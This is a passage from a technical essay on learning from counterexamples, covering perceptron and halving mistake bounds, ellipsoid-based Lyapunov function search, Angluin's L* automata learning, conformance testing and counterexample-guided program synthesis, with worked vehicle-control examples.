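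The *perceptron*, which Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, starts with all its coefficients at 0. It adds the input's features to its coefficients when it wrongly predicts a slide, and subtracts them when it wrongly predicts that the car holds. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) credits Novikoff with the first bound based on a margin, in 1962. The proof compares the current coefficients w with the true ones w* in two ways.

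- Multiply each coefficient in w by the matching one in w* and add up the products. This sum, written w·w*, rises by at least γ with every mistake, because the true rule puts the input at least γ on the correct side. After M mistakes it is at least Mγ.
- The squared length of w rises by at most R² with every mistake. Adding or subtracting an input contributes its own squared length, which is at most R², and a second term that is never positive, because w had the input on the wrong side. After M mistakes the length of w is at most R√M.

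Since w* has length 1, w·w* can't exceed the length of w. So Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore

M ≤ (R/γ)².

If R is 1 and the margin is 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of features. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that a large margin is intuitively easier to achieve with more features.

With enough features, no learner can improve on this bound. If there are 100 features, an adversary can ask 100 questions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Whatever the answers are, a rule with coefficients of 0.1 and −0.1 fits them all. Its squared coefficients add up to 1 and its margin is 0.1, so the adversary can contradict the learner all 100 times.

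The perceptron can also learn the five dangerous conditions, since a drive fails exactly when the number of them present is more than one half. But its mistake bound is much higher than Winnow's. If all 1,024 conditions may be present at once, R² is 1,025 with the constant feature, and the perceptron's bound is 21,525 mistakes, while Winnow's is 102. Littlestone cites experiments by Hampson and Volper in which the mistakes of a classical perceptron grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. If no drive ever has more than 20 conditions present, the perceptron's bound falls to 441.

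### Halving the space of coefficients

When the margin is small and there are few features, halving gives a much better guarantee than the perceptron. There are infinitely many linear rules, but a margin makes it possible to replace them with a finite list. Kakade, in *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*, rounds each of the d coefficients to a multiple of γ/(2dR). Rounding changes the score of any input by at most γ/2, so the rounded version of the true rule still gives the right answer everywhere. Each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, which leaves about 4dR/γ + 1 possible values. Halving over all the combinations makes at most

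d log₂(4dR/γ + 1)

mistakes, with the number of values rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose the engineers use ten features and the margin is a thousandth of R. The perceptron's bound is a million mistakes, and the halving bound is 152. If they use 1,000 features and the margin is a tenth of R, the perceptron's bound is 100 and the halving bound is 15,287. The perceptron's bound is large when the margin is small, whereas the halving bound is large when there are many features.

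With ten features, the list for halving has about 10⁴⁶ rules, too many to run the vote. Kakade notes that a variant based on the *ellipsoid method*, an algorithm from linear programming, is efficient. It treats a rule's coefficients as a point in d-dimensional space and measures the set of remaining rules by volume instead of counting them.

Suppose the learner always predicts with the rule at the centre of the remaining set. When a prediction is wrong, the learner discards every set of coefficients that also puts the input on the wrong side. These fill a half-space with the centre inside it or on its edge, so discarding them removes a large share of the remaining volume. If a rule's coefficients lie within a distance of γ/R of the true ones, its scores are off by at most γ, so it never puts an input on the wrong side and is never discarded. The remaining set therefore always contains a ball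 of radius γ/R, and the learner can make no more mistakes once another one would leave less volume than the ball's.

The number of mistakes depends on which centre the learner uses. A cut through the centre of gravity leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, or about 63%. For ten features and a margin of R/1,000, this gives a bound of about 150 mistakes, but finding the centre of gravity takes a great deal of computation. The ellipsoid method encloses the remaining rules in an ellipsoid and uses its centre. After each mistake, it draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that is left. This takes only a few matrix operations, but the volume shrinks more slowly, and the bound rises to about 1,520.

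Newer methods combine good bounds with practical computation. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses one by Jiang and colleagues, which needs on the order of d log(dR/s) queries to find a point in a convex target set inside a ball of radius R, or else to show that the set contains no ball of radius s. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

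The margin is also unnecessary if bad mistakes count more heavily than slight ones. *Margin-Independent Online Multiclass Learning via Convex Geometry* (2021) gives a learner for linear rules whose total loss is at most of order d log d. With a margin γ, the same learner makes on the order of d log(1/γ) + d log d mistakes, which matches the best halving methods when γ is at most 1/d. In the bend example, bisection may make mistakes forever, but their distances from the true limit are at most 64 km/h, then 32, then 16 and so on, which add up to at most 128 km/h.

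### A buffer against the planner

A planner is likely to break the margin assumption, because it drives at the model's limit, which approaches the true boundary as the model improves. The engineers can't move the true boundary away from the routes, but they can require a buffer around the model's boundary. Suppose the planner may use a plan only if the model gives it a score of at least β. After an exploit, the engineers change the coefficients by the smallest amount that lowers the failed plan's score to 0.

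This limits the number of exploits without any assumption about the margin. The true coefficients also give the failed plan a score of 0 or less, so each correction moves the model's coefficients closer to the true ones, reducing the squared distance between them by at least (β/R)². If both sets of coefficients have length at most 1 at the start, the squared distance starts at no more than 4, so there can be at most 4(R/β)² exploits, or 400 if the buffer β is a tenth of R.

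The buffer rules out some good plans, because the model now rejects every route that scores between 0 and β. Repeated corrections can also shrink the coefficients, so fewer routes reach the required score.

### Certificates of stability

The volume argument also applies when a program looks for a proof that a system is safe. Suppose a car drifts off the centre line of its lane and the steering brings it back. The car's state is its offset x from the line and its sideways speed v. A *Lyapunov function* assigns a number to every state. The number is 0 when the car is on the line with no sideways speed and positive in every other state, and it always falls as the car moves, like energy that the system keeps losing. If such a function exists, the car must settle on the line.

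Finding a valid function by hand is difficult, so many methods use a loop of proposals and corrections. A learner proposes a function, and a *verifier*, a program that searches all the states, either confirms it or returns a state where it fails. This is an equivalence query, except that many functions may be valid and the learner can find any of them rather than a particular hidden target.

Suppose the steering gives the car a sideways acceleration of −x − v, and the learner considers functions of the form

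V = x² + a·xv + b·v²,

with a between −2 and 2 and b between 0 and 2. It starts in the middle, with a = 0 and b = 1, so V = x² + v². The verifier returns the state x = 1, v = 0, where the car is off the line and momentarily has no sideways speed. In this state V changes at the rate −a, which is 0, so V isn't falling.

Every function with a ≤ 0 fails in the same state, so the counterexample rules out half of the rectangle of candidates. The learner moves to the middle of the other half, a = 1 and b = 1, which gives V = x² + xv + v². This function is positive everywhere except at the origin and falls at a rate equal to its own value, so the search ends after one counterexample.

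### Why a ball of valid functions ends the search

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, turned this into a general method for systems whose controller has not yet been designed. They look for a *control Lyapunov function*, meaning a function for which every state has some available control input that reduces its value. They write it as a sum of r fixed terms, such as x², xv and v², with unknown coefficients. When the verifier finds a state where the proposed function fails, they query a *demonstrator* for the control input it would use there. The demonstrator is an existing controller that seems to work but has not been proved to. In their experiments it was a slow controller that plans ahead by numerical optimisation.

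Because the counterexample state and the demonstrated input are fixed, the requirements that V be positive in that state and fall under that input are linear in the unknown coefficients. Each requirement restricts the coefficients to a half-space, so the remaining candidates form a convex region with flat sides. The function just proposed fails at least one requirement, so it lies outside the new region or on its edge. If it was near the centre of the old region, the requirements remove much of that region.

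Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan choose the centre by finding the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region and proposing its midpoint. In 2017 they tracked the volume of the whole region. Each cut leaves at most 1 − 1/r of that volume, which gives a number of iterations of order r². The journal version, *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018), tracks the volume of the ellipsoid instead. After each cut, the largest ellipsoid that fits has at most 8/9 of the volume of the previous one, whatever r is.

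Suppose that around some valid set of coefficients there is a ball of radius δ in which every function satisfies the requirements in every state under the demonstrator's inputs. No counterexample can remove any part of this ball. The largest ellipsoid therefore never has less volume than the ball, so the cuts must stop. If the coefficients start between −Δ and Δ, the number of iterations is at most

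r ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8).

For Δ = 100 and δ = 0.001, the values in the 2018 experiments, this is about 98 iterations per coefficient. With 36 coefficients the limit is about 3,520, while the older argument gives about 14,700. *Sharp Volume Contraction of a Centrally Cut John Ellipsoid* (2026) refines the ellipsoid argument with a sharp factor for each number of dimensions. (The John ellipsoid is another name for the largest ellipsoid inside a convex region.)

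If the ellipsoid becomes smaller than the ball, the program stops and reports failure. This shows only that no ball of suitable functions exists for these terms and this demonstrator, not that the system is unstable. There may still be a valid function that stops working after a tiny change to its coefficients, or one that needs different control inputs from those the demonstrator chose. A faulty demonstrator can therefore make the search fail, but it can't make the verifier accept a wrong function.

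### How many iterations it took

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan tested the 2018 method on eight control problems, including a two-wheeled robot, an inverted pendulum on a cart and a small ducted-fan aircraft. The successful runs took 25 to 124 iterations and one to 54 minutes. The 2017 version had needed 31 to 536 iterations, and the highest count was for two bicycle robots that the program treated as a single system.

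They also compared three ways of choosing the next function. One uses the centre of the largest ball inside the region, which is quick to compute but does not guarantee any reduction in volume. Another uses the *analytic centre*, the point that maximises the product of the gaps to all the constraints. The table gives the number of iterations on six of the problems. The limit applies only to the ellipsoid centre.

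| System | Coefficients | Ball centre | Analytic centre | Ellipsoid centre | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle robot | 10 | 99 | 31 | 25 | about 980 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10 | 163 | 57 | 50 | about 980 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 10 | 185 | 95 | 76 | about 980 |
| Aircraft in forward flight | 10 | 676 | 113 | 64 | about 980 |
| Aircraft hovering | 21 | 499 | 146 | 116 | about 2,050 |
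| Two bicycle robots | 36 | 759 | 96 | 81 | about 3,520 |

With the ellipsoid centre, the runs took between 2% and 8% of the guaranteed maximum number of iterations. The guarantee assumes that every counterexample is the least helpful one possible, but the verifier's were usually more helpful. Asking the verifier for the state where the function fails worst reduced the iterations further, from 116 to 75 for the hovering aircraft. But these states took so long to find that the total time rose from 54 to 82 minutes.

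Counterexamples were much more efficient than random samples. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan ran a version that fits a function to randomly chosen states and then checks it. This version succeeded in all ten trials only for the bicycle robot, where its best trial needed 55 demonstrations, compared with seven when the verifier chose the states. For the hovering aircraft and the pair of bicycle robots, no trial found a valid function within the two-hour limit.

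All eight problems also had runs that ended in failure, after 32 to 225 iterations. The exact check takes a lot of computation, so the verifier solves an easier problem that may reject a valid function. When it does, the counterexample it returns may not correspond to any real state, but it still eliminates candidates, possibly including all the valid ones. When Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan made the check more precise, every problem succeeded. If a repair loop ends without a model, the team should therefore check its counterexamples before giving up on its class of models.

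### Later methods

Other researchers have used the analytic centre, even though its guarantee is much weaker. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) chose it because it suits sets of candidates described by linear matrix inequalities, and *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) applied it to systems controlled by a neural network. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) quotes a bound for this method. For ten coefficients between 0 and 1 and a ball of radius 0.01, the bound allows about 20 million queries, while the ellipsoid centre needs at most about 330. On the problems in the table, the analytic centre took at most about 1.8 times as many iterations as the ellipsoid centre, so the gap between the guarantees is a poor guide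 to how the methods compare in practice.

A loop that doesn't choose its proposals near the centre of the region of remaining candidates may have no guaranteed limit on the number of counterexamples. *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions* (2025) describes a method that fits the coefficients to sampled states by linear programming, adds a verifier's counterexample to the samples and solves again. Each counterexample rules out the last proposal, but if the solver returned a point near a corner of the region, the cut may remove only a sliver, and the volume argument gives no limit. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) applies cuts to the safe region itself, excluding each failing state with a new half-space, and stops after a maximum number of cuts if the check hasn't succeeded. Each cut also shrinks the certified region, so a planner that has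 to stay inside it loses some routes.

The argument also depends on the remaining candidates forming a convex region. In *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022) studied functions made of a fixed number of linear pieces. A counterexample can leave a choice of which piece should cover the failing state, and each choice gives a different region. They proved that deciding whether a valid function of this kind exists is NP-hard. Their first algorithm might never terminate, so they added a cutting-plane argument to make it do so.

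All the verifiers described so far, except Hsieh and colleagues', check a function against equations for the system. If the equations leave out tyre temperature, for example, the certificate holds for the equations, but the real car may still slide. Hsieh and colleagues instead observe the system itself and assume a known limit on how fast its behaviour can change from one state to the next. One measurement then gives information about a whole neighbourhood of states, so the verifier can certify a function region by region, taking more measurements only where the existing ones don't settle the question.

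They prove that their loop ends, either by finding a valid function or by concluding that their class contains none. For systems with two or three state variables, it needed a few thousand measurements. An earlier method that spaced its measurements evenly used nine million on one system with two variables. In the best case, the new loop needed less than 0.01% as many measurements as the earlier method. If the verifier sets the assumed limit too low, it may certify a function that fails between two measurements.

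## Finite-state machines

In the steering example, the engineers could measure the car's state at any moment, but they can't directly observe the state of many electronic controllers. What a button does may depend on the buttons the driver pressed before it, and the engineers see only how the controller responds.

The usual model of such a system is a *deterministic finite automaton*, or finite-state machine. It has n states, one of which is the starting state. The current state and the input together determine the next state, and each state has an output, 0 or 1. The learner now asks about whole sequences of inputs, and the answer is the output of the state where the machine ends up. If the states were visible, the engineers could fill in the transitions one by one. Because the states are hidden, the engineers have to infer the transitions and even the number of states.

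Angluin (1987) solved this problem in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* with an algorithm called L*, which is unrelated to the hidden set L* in her query game. Besides equivalence queries, the algorithm uses *membership queries*, in which the learner picks an input sequence and finds out the true output. To make a membership query on a controller, the learner resets it, enters the sequence and looks at the result.

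### The observation table

Suppose a delivery car has a start button. The first press starts the engine. The second press stops it and trips an anti-theft lock, after which the engine won't run until a workshop resets the car. The engineers don't know about the lock. They write p for a press and w for a minute's wait, and the output is 1 if the engine is running at the end of the sequence. The true machine has three states: off, running and locked.

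L* records its results in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs and each column for an ending. Each entry is the output after the row's sequence followed by the column's ending. The upper rows are sequences that lead to the states found so far, and the lower rows extend each upper row by one input. At the start, the empty sequence is the only upper row and the only column.

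1. The engineers test the empty sequence, p and w, and get 0, 1 and 0. A table is *closed* if every lower row matches some upper row. The row for p matches none, so a press leads to a state that the upper rows don't cover. L* moves p to the upper rows, and the engineers test pp and pw, which give 0 and 1. The table is now closed.
2. L* turns each distinct upper row into a state and proposes a machine. It has two states, off and running. A press switches between them and waiting changes nothing.
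3. The planner uses this model for a delivery. It starts the engine, stops it while the driver unloads, and starts it again. The model predicts 1 after ppp, but the engine stays dead, so this exploit is a counterexample.
4. L* adds every beginning of the counterexample to the upper rows, in this case pp and ppp. A table is *consistent* if upper rows that match still match after any further input. The rows for the empty sequence and for pp both contain 0, but one more press gives 1 after the first and 0 after the second. L* therefore adds a column for the ending p, which separates them.

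| Sequence | Output with no ending | Output after the ending p |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| p | 1 | 0 |
| pp | 0 | 0 |
| ppp | 0 | 0 |
| w | 0 | 1 |
| pw | 1 | 0 |
| ppw | 0 | 0 |
| pppp | 0 | 0 |
| pppw | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows, which are the upper ones, contain three different patterns, corresponding to off, running and locked. L* proposes the machine with these three states, and it is correct. The engineers needed one counterexample and 13 experiments.

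*Learning Automata* (2024), a course handout adapted from Angluin's paper, describes the general procedure. The learner repeats the two repairs until the table is closed and consistent, and only then proposes a machine.

### Each counterexample adds a state

If two rows differ, some ending gives different outputs after the two sequences, so the sequences lead to different states of the true machine. The true machine has n states, so the table can never have more than n different upper rows. Each repair adds at least one, so the repairs between two proposals must end.

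Every counterexample adds at least one different upper row to the L* table, and so at least one state to the proposed machine. New columns can only split rows that used to match. If the number of different upper rows stayed the same, each old state would therefore correspond to exactly one new state with the same output and transitions, and L* would propose the old machine again. That is impossible, because a machine built from a closed and consistent table gives the right output for every sequence in the table, and the table now contains the counterexample, which the old machine gets wrong.

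The first proposal has at least one state and no proposal has more than n, so there are at most n − 1 counterexamples and n equivalence queries. The engineers don't need to know n. No single bound on the number of counterexamples holds for all finite-state machines, but the loop ends for each of them.

A controller with a simple wiring diagram can have many states. Ten independent on-off switches make 1,024 states, so the guarantee allows up to 1,023 counterexamples. If engineers knew that the switches were independent and could observe each one, they could instead learn ten two-state machines with at most one counterexample each.

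For some systems the counterexamples never end. Suppose each start drains a battery by one unit, each minute of waiting recharges it by one, and the charge has no upper limit. Any finite-state model treats two different charge levels as the same state, and enough starts in a row will expose the difference. A real battery has a maximum charge, but with a thousand levels the bound is about a thousand counterexamples. L* also requires that the same sequence always give the same output. If the engine sometimes fails to start in the cold, the table may not describe any machine.

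### What the experiments cost

According to *Bounds in Query Learning*, L* needs on the order of mn² membership queries to learn a machine with n states if no counterexample is longer than m symbols. With 20 states, two input symbols and counterexamples of up to 30 symbols, its table may grow to about 1,770 rows and 20 columns, or about 35,000 queries.

An experiment can do the same damage as an exploit. In the example, eight of the 13 experiments tripped the lock. The car went to the workshop nine times, including once for the planner's failed delivery, before the engineers had a correct three-state model. The bound of n − 1 therefore limits harmful failures only if the engineers can experiment on a test bench, where failures do little harm.

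A more informative output can let L* find a state without a counterexample. Suppose a dashboard light comes on when the lock trips, so the output is off, running or locked. The row for pp then matches no earlier row, and L* finds the third state. If the engineers also know that a locked car stays locked, they can skip every longer sequence that begins with pp. They then need five experiments, only one of which trips the lock.

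*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) develops this idea for systems in which only errors can follow an error, such as a network connection after it closes. Its learner builds on L#, a successor of L* that stores its observations in a tree, and in which every counterexample also reveals a new state. The learner stops each experiment at the first error and can use a *reference*, a description of which sequences the engineers expect to cause errors. For a toy four-input version of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, an exactly correct reference reduces a suite of seven test sequences to one, a greeting followed by a key exchange. In the paper's experiments, strong knowledge of which sequences cause errors sped up learning by orders of magnitude, and limited knowledge by about one order of magnitude.

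### Counterexamples alone

*Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves that a learner may need far too many counterexamples if it must propose finite-state machines and can't run experiments of its own. No learner restricted in this way can guarantee finding the true machine with the number and size of its proposals both growing only polynomially with the size of that machine.

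Her proof uses sequences of n blocks, each containing 2n inputs. For each block, a target machine has a fixed position from 1 to n, and it checks whether the block's two halves have the same input at that position. The machine outputs 1 if all n pairs match. Each block has n possible positions, so there are nⁿ target machines, and none needs more than 3n² + 2 states.

Whatever small machine the learner proposes, the adversary has a reply that reveals almost nothing. There are two cases.

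- The proposal outputs 0 on some sequence in which both halves of every block are identical. All the target machines output 1 on that sequence, so the counterexample rules out none of them.
- The proposal outputs 1 on all such sequences. A block's first half can be any of 2ⁿ strings, and a small machine has too few states to remember which one it was. Some two halves x and y that differ in more than a quarter of their positions must lead it to the same state, so it can't tell the block yx from the block xx. The adversary uses a mismatched block of this kind in every place and reports that the true output is 0. A target machine outputs 1 on this sequence only if every position it checks is among the fewer than three quarters that agree. The reply therefore rules out at most a fraction (3/4)ⁿ of the targets.

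For n = 100, the target machines have at most 30,002 states. If the learner proposes only machines with up to about 400,000 states, the adversary can keep returning counterexamples for about three trillion rounds. A majority vote over the same 100¹⁰⁰ targets would make at most 664 mistakes, but Angluin points out that no machine of polynomial size computes the majority vote, so the learner can't propose it.

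She calls the adversary's reply an *approximate fingerprint*, because almost no target shares the proposal's output on it. The mountain roads are the simplest case, in which each proposal has an input on which no other candidate gives the same output. Gavaldà (1994), in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*, proved the converse, that every class without approximate fingerprints has a strategy that identifies the target with polynomially many equivalence queries, although carrying it out may take too much computation.

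Angluin's result concerns learners who must be exactly right and must propose machines. It does not rule out approximate learning from random tests, or prediction by other means.

Experiments alone aren't enough either. Suppose a particular sequence of 20 presses and waits opens a hidden service mode. A machine with 22 states can describe this, but the engineers may have to try all 1,048,576 sequences to find the right one. An equivalence query on a model without the service mode returns the sequence immediately.

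### What the experiments buy

Halving limits how many counterexamples the engineers would need if they ran no experiments. A machine with 20 states and two inputs has 40 transitions and 20 binary outputs, so there are 20⁴⁰ × 2²⁰ possible descriptions. Renaming the 19 states other than the starting state doesn't change the behaviour, so there are at most about 10⁴¹ different machines, and halving makes at most 136 mistakes.

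No learner without experiments can guarantee fewer than 48 counterexamples on 20-state machines. In some of these machines, 16 states form a row, and each wait moves the machine one step along it. Each state in the row can have either output. A press in any of them leads to one of the other four states, which waiting visits in a cycle with outputs 0, 0, 1, 1. The state the press leads to determines the next two outputs, and all four pairs are possible. The row gives 16 input sequences and the presses give 32. These 48 sequences can have any pattern of outputs, so the VC dimension is at least 48.

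L* needs at most 19 counterexamples for these machines, so experiments (membership queries) reduce the number of exploits, but they don't reduce total feedback by much. Auer and Long (1999) proved in *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries* that the optimal mistake bound without membership queries is within a constant factor of the smallest possible number of mistakes plus membership queries. Daga and Ramu report that the best possible factor is 1/log₂(4/3), or about 2.41. A class with an optimal mistake bound of 100 therefore needs at least 42 mistakes and experiments combined.

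The theorem counts experiments and mistakes equally. If only counterexamples are counted, their number can fall much further. *Asking Questions to Minimize Errors* considers rules that predict a failure when all the conditions on at least one of k lists hold. When there are n conditions and k is at most of order log n, exactly k counterexamples are necessary and sufficient for a learner that runs a reasonable number of experiments. The best earlier bound was exponential in k.

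For finite-state machines, L* can use far more experiments in total than halving makes mistakes, about 35,000 compared with 136 in the example with 20 states. But with L*, the engineers don't have to take a vote among 10⁴¹ machines, and L* never proposes a machine larger than the true one. They also see fewer failures on the road, though they run more tests on the bench.

*Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag) gives a general bound for proper learners that use both equivalence and membership queries. The bound depends on the Littlestone dimension d and the *consistency dimension* c, the smallest number such that, for every function outside the class, there are c inputs on which no candidate fully agrees with it. The learner keeps a version space, whose Littlestone dimension is k, and does one of three things in each round.

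1. If both answers to some input would lower the dimension, it asks about that input.
2. Otherwise it works out the standard optimal algorithm's prediction for every input. If these predictions form a member of the class, it proposes that member, and a counterexample lowers the dimension.
3. If they don't, there are c inputs on which no candidate agrees with all the predictions. The learner asks about c − 1 of them. If an answer contradicts a prediction, the dimension falls. If none does, the truth must contradict the prediction on the last input, and the dimension falls again.

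Each drop in the dimension takes at most c − 1 queries, so when c ≥ 2 the total is at most (c − 1)d + 1. Without membership queries, the learner in the third case has to try the c possibilities one after another, and the bound rises to c^d.

For machines with n states, c is at most n(n + 1). The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that if no n-state machine computes a function, there are n + 1 sequences that the function treats differently from one another. For each of the n(n + 1)/2 pairs, some ending separates the two sequences, and adding it to both gives two inputs. With 20 states, c is at most 420 and d at most 136, so about 57,000 queries are always enough. This bound, unlike the one for L*, doesn't grow with the length of the counterexamples. If counterexamples can have 1,000 inputs, the table of L* may need more than a million entries. But Chase and Freitag's learner has to compute the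 Littlestone dimension of enormous sets of machines, so it doesn't replace L* in practice.

### Tests instead of an oracle

Angluin also worked out how many random tests can stand in for the oracle. She replaced the i-th equivalence query with

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random tests. If the model is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the sequences that the tests come from, it passes all of them with probability at most δ/2^i. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all the proposals, however many there are. With ε and δ both 1%, the first proposal needs 530 tests, the twentieth needs 1,847, and all twenty together need about 23,800.

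The engineers can then be 99% confident that the final model is wrong on at most 1% of random sequences, but it may not be exactly right. If they test random sequences of 20 inputs, a model without the hidden service mode has a 99.8% chance of passing all 1,847 tests, because it is wrong on only one sequence in a million. A planner may still choose that sequence.

Engineers can also choose the tests systematically. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes one way, the *W-method* of Chow and Vasilevskii. Each test consists of a sequence that reaches one of the model's states, a middle part, and an ending that distinguishes the states. If the middle parts include every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, any system that passes all the tests and has at most k more states than the model behaves exactly like the model.

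With k = 0, the suite gives L* no new information, because the rows of the L* table already contain every way of reaching a state and taking one more step, and the columns contain the endings. The engineers therefore have to allow for at least one extra state. For the two-state model of the start button, the suite with k = 1 has 11 sequences, including ppp, so the engineers would have discovered the lock before the planner did.

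The suites grow quickly with k. For a model with 20 states, ten inputs and five endings, k = 2 requires up to about 111,000 tests and k = 3 about 1.1 million. Kruger and colleagues point out that for any finite suite there is a wrong model that passes it. To be sure of finding the service mode from a one-state model, the engineers would have to allow for 21 extra states and run more than eight million sequences.

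Systematic tests seem to work better than random ones. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) cites experiments in which W-method test suites detected faults much better than random tests did, even in systems with more states than the suites allowed for. The paper focuses mainly on how much testing is needed, because testing has become the main bottleneck when engineers learn models of real systems.

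### Protocols and controllers

Security researchers use these methods on network software whose code they can't see. One version, *black-box checking*, proposed by Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis in 1999, is close to the planner's loop. A program searches the current model for a sequence of messages that breaks a safety rule, and the researchers run that sequence on the real system. If the system breaks the rule too, they have found a bug. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample, and the learner uses it to correct the model. When the search finds no violation, the researchers run tests like those the W-method generates.

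Most projects check only the final model and skip the intermediate ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, using 77 models that earlier projects had learned from real protocol software and embedded controllers in place of the real systems. Where the learner could complete the model, checking every intermediate version found the violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the final one. On industrial problems from a 2019 verification challenge, checking every version found 94% of the safety violations, although the learner could not always complete the model.

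The projects that produced these benchmarks had found real faults. Learning the behaviour of five Bluetooth Low Energy chips exposed several crashes and a security vulnerability. A study of three servers for SSH, a protocol for remote login, found that each violated at least one functional requirement of the standard.

Newer tools automate more of the process. *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) describes a tool chain that learns a protocol as a finite-state machine, labels its states with security-relevant properties, and checks it against general security rules. The tools can turn any violation they find into a concrete sequence of messages for the real device.

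Learning a complete model is still often impractical. Kruger and colleagues write that learning a large real system often takes more than a day, especially when it accepts many different inputs, and that tests make up most of the interactions with the system. Pellen and colleagues write that nobody can be certain a learned model is correct without a strong assumption, such as a limit on the number of states, and that these assumptions are usually unrealistic. Their main goal is therefore to find bugs quickly.

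Even before the model is complete, a planner can use a limit on the number of states to work out the most counterexamples L* could still need. If the model has 40 states and the engineers are sure that the controller has at most 60, L* needs at most 20 more counterexamples, whether they come from tests or from failed plans.

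## Programs synthesised from counterexamples

L* builds its machine state by state, mostly from its own experiments. Engineers who want a finished program can use *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), which leaves the search to general-purpose tools. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, trace the method to work on *sketches*, which are partial programs with holes for the computer to fill in. Besides the sketch, the engineers write a *specification*, which states precisely what the finished program must do. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the method's two-phase loop.

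1. A solver fills the holes so that the program meets the specification on every input collected so far.
2. A verifier searches all possible inputs for one on which the program violates the specification. If there is none, the program is correct. Otherwise the input joins the collection and the solver tries again.

The search for Lyapunov functions followed the same pattern.

### Four rounds

Suppose a car's anti-lock brakes have to estimate the car's speed from two wheel sensors. A wheel that is about to lock turns too slowly, so the program should return the larger of the two readings. The readings x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the sketch is

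if A < B, return C; otherwise return D.

Each of the four holes can be x, y or 0, which makes 3⁴ = 81 programs. One possible run goes as follows.

| Round | Proposed program | Counterexample (x, y) | Correct output | Programs that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | return x | (0, 5) | 5 | 27 |
| 2 | return y | (5, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | if 0 < y, return y; otherwise return x | (7, 3) | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | if x < y, return y; otherwise return x | none | | |

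The program in round 3 fits the first two examples only because both contain a zero. If the verifier had returned (3, 7) and then (7, 3) instead, only two programs would have fitted, both of them correct, and that round would have been unnecessary.

### Why the loop ends

With any finite list of candidates, a solver that always proposes a program fitting the examples so far needs at most one counterexample for each wrong program. Here 79 of the 81 programs are wrong, so it needs at most 79 counterexamples.

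*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) adds that there are finitely many counterexamples, and none can come up twice. A program whose only input is one byte therefore needs at most 256 counterexamples, however many holes its sketch has.

Both limits can be very large. Suppose a program unlocks the car when the driver enters a certain 32-bit code, and the sketch has a hole for that code. Each counterexample may rule out only the last guess, so the loop can take 4,294,967,295 counterexamples to find the code.

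Halving does far better, making at most five mistakes on the brake problem. It also works with more than two possible outputs, because if the most common output is wrong, the correct output had at most half of the votes.

This logarithmic bound doesn't apply to an ordinary solver, because it returns the first program it finds that fits the counterexamples so far. To propose the majority vote, the solver would have to keep track of every remaining program. A vote that passed the verifier would meet the specification, but it might be billions of times longer than the program the engineers wanted. A solver that chose its proposals carefully from the sketch could also succeed with only a logarithmic number of them on average, if the counterexamples were random or symmetric.

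### Choosing the inputs

The solver can also choose inputs itself, if someone can supply the correct outputs. Jha and Seshia describe a method that uses *distinguishing inputs*. The solver finds two programs that fit all the examples but give different outputs on some input, then requests the correct output for that input. The answer rules out at least one of the two programs, but possibly no others. To get a logarithmic bound, the solver needs inputs that split the remaining programs more evenly.

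In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) weight each program written by a language model based on the probability the model assigns to it, and group together programs that agree on a random sample of inputs. They then ask about the input whose answer should give the most information, and stop when one group has more than half of the weight.

Suppose that, for every question, even the likeliest answer has probability at most 2^−γ. Each answer then multiplies the correct group's share of the weight by at least 2^γ. If its share starts at p, where p is at most one half, the number of questions is at most

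(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p)) + 1,

with the first term rounded down. If p is one in a thousand and every question splits the weight at least as evenly as a coin toss (γ = 1), nine questions are enough.

This bound limits the number of questions, but the answer may still be wrong. If all 81 brake programs have equal weight, (3, 7) is one of the best first questions, and 27 programs are consistent with the answer. Of these, 20 always return y, because the sketch has many ways of writing that program. Together they have 74% of the remaining weight, so the search stops after one question with the wrong program. Chan and Cotterell found that language models were overconfident in a similar way. The group with the most weight at the start was correct far less often than its weight suggested.

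In tests on 1,114 Python functions, the method's questions were guaranteed to yield 0.70 to 0.99 bits of information on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for random inputs or inputs chosen for variety. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B and one starting example, the method used an average of 9.0 examples and found the right function 22.9% of the time. When the same model chose its own inputs, it used 19.5 examples and succeeded 14.8% of the time. Better questions reduce the number of examples needed, but they can't make up for a model that rarely writes the right program.

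### Endless lists of programs

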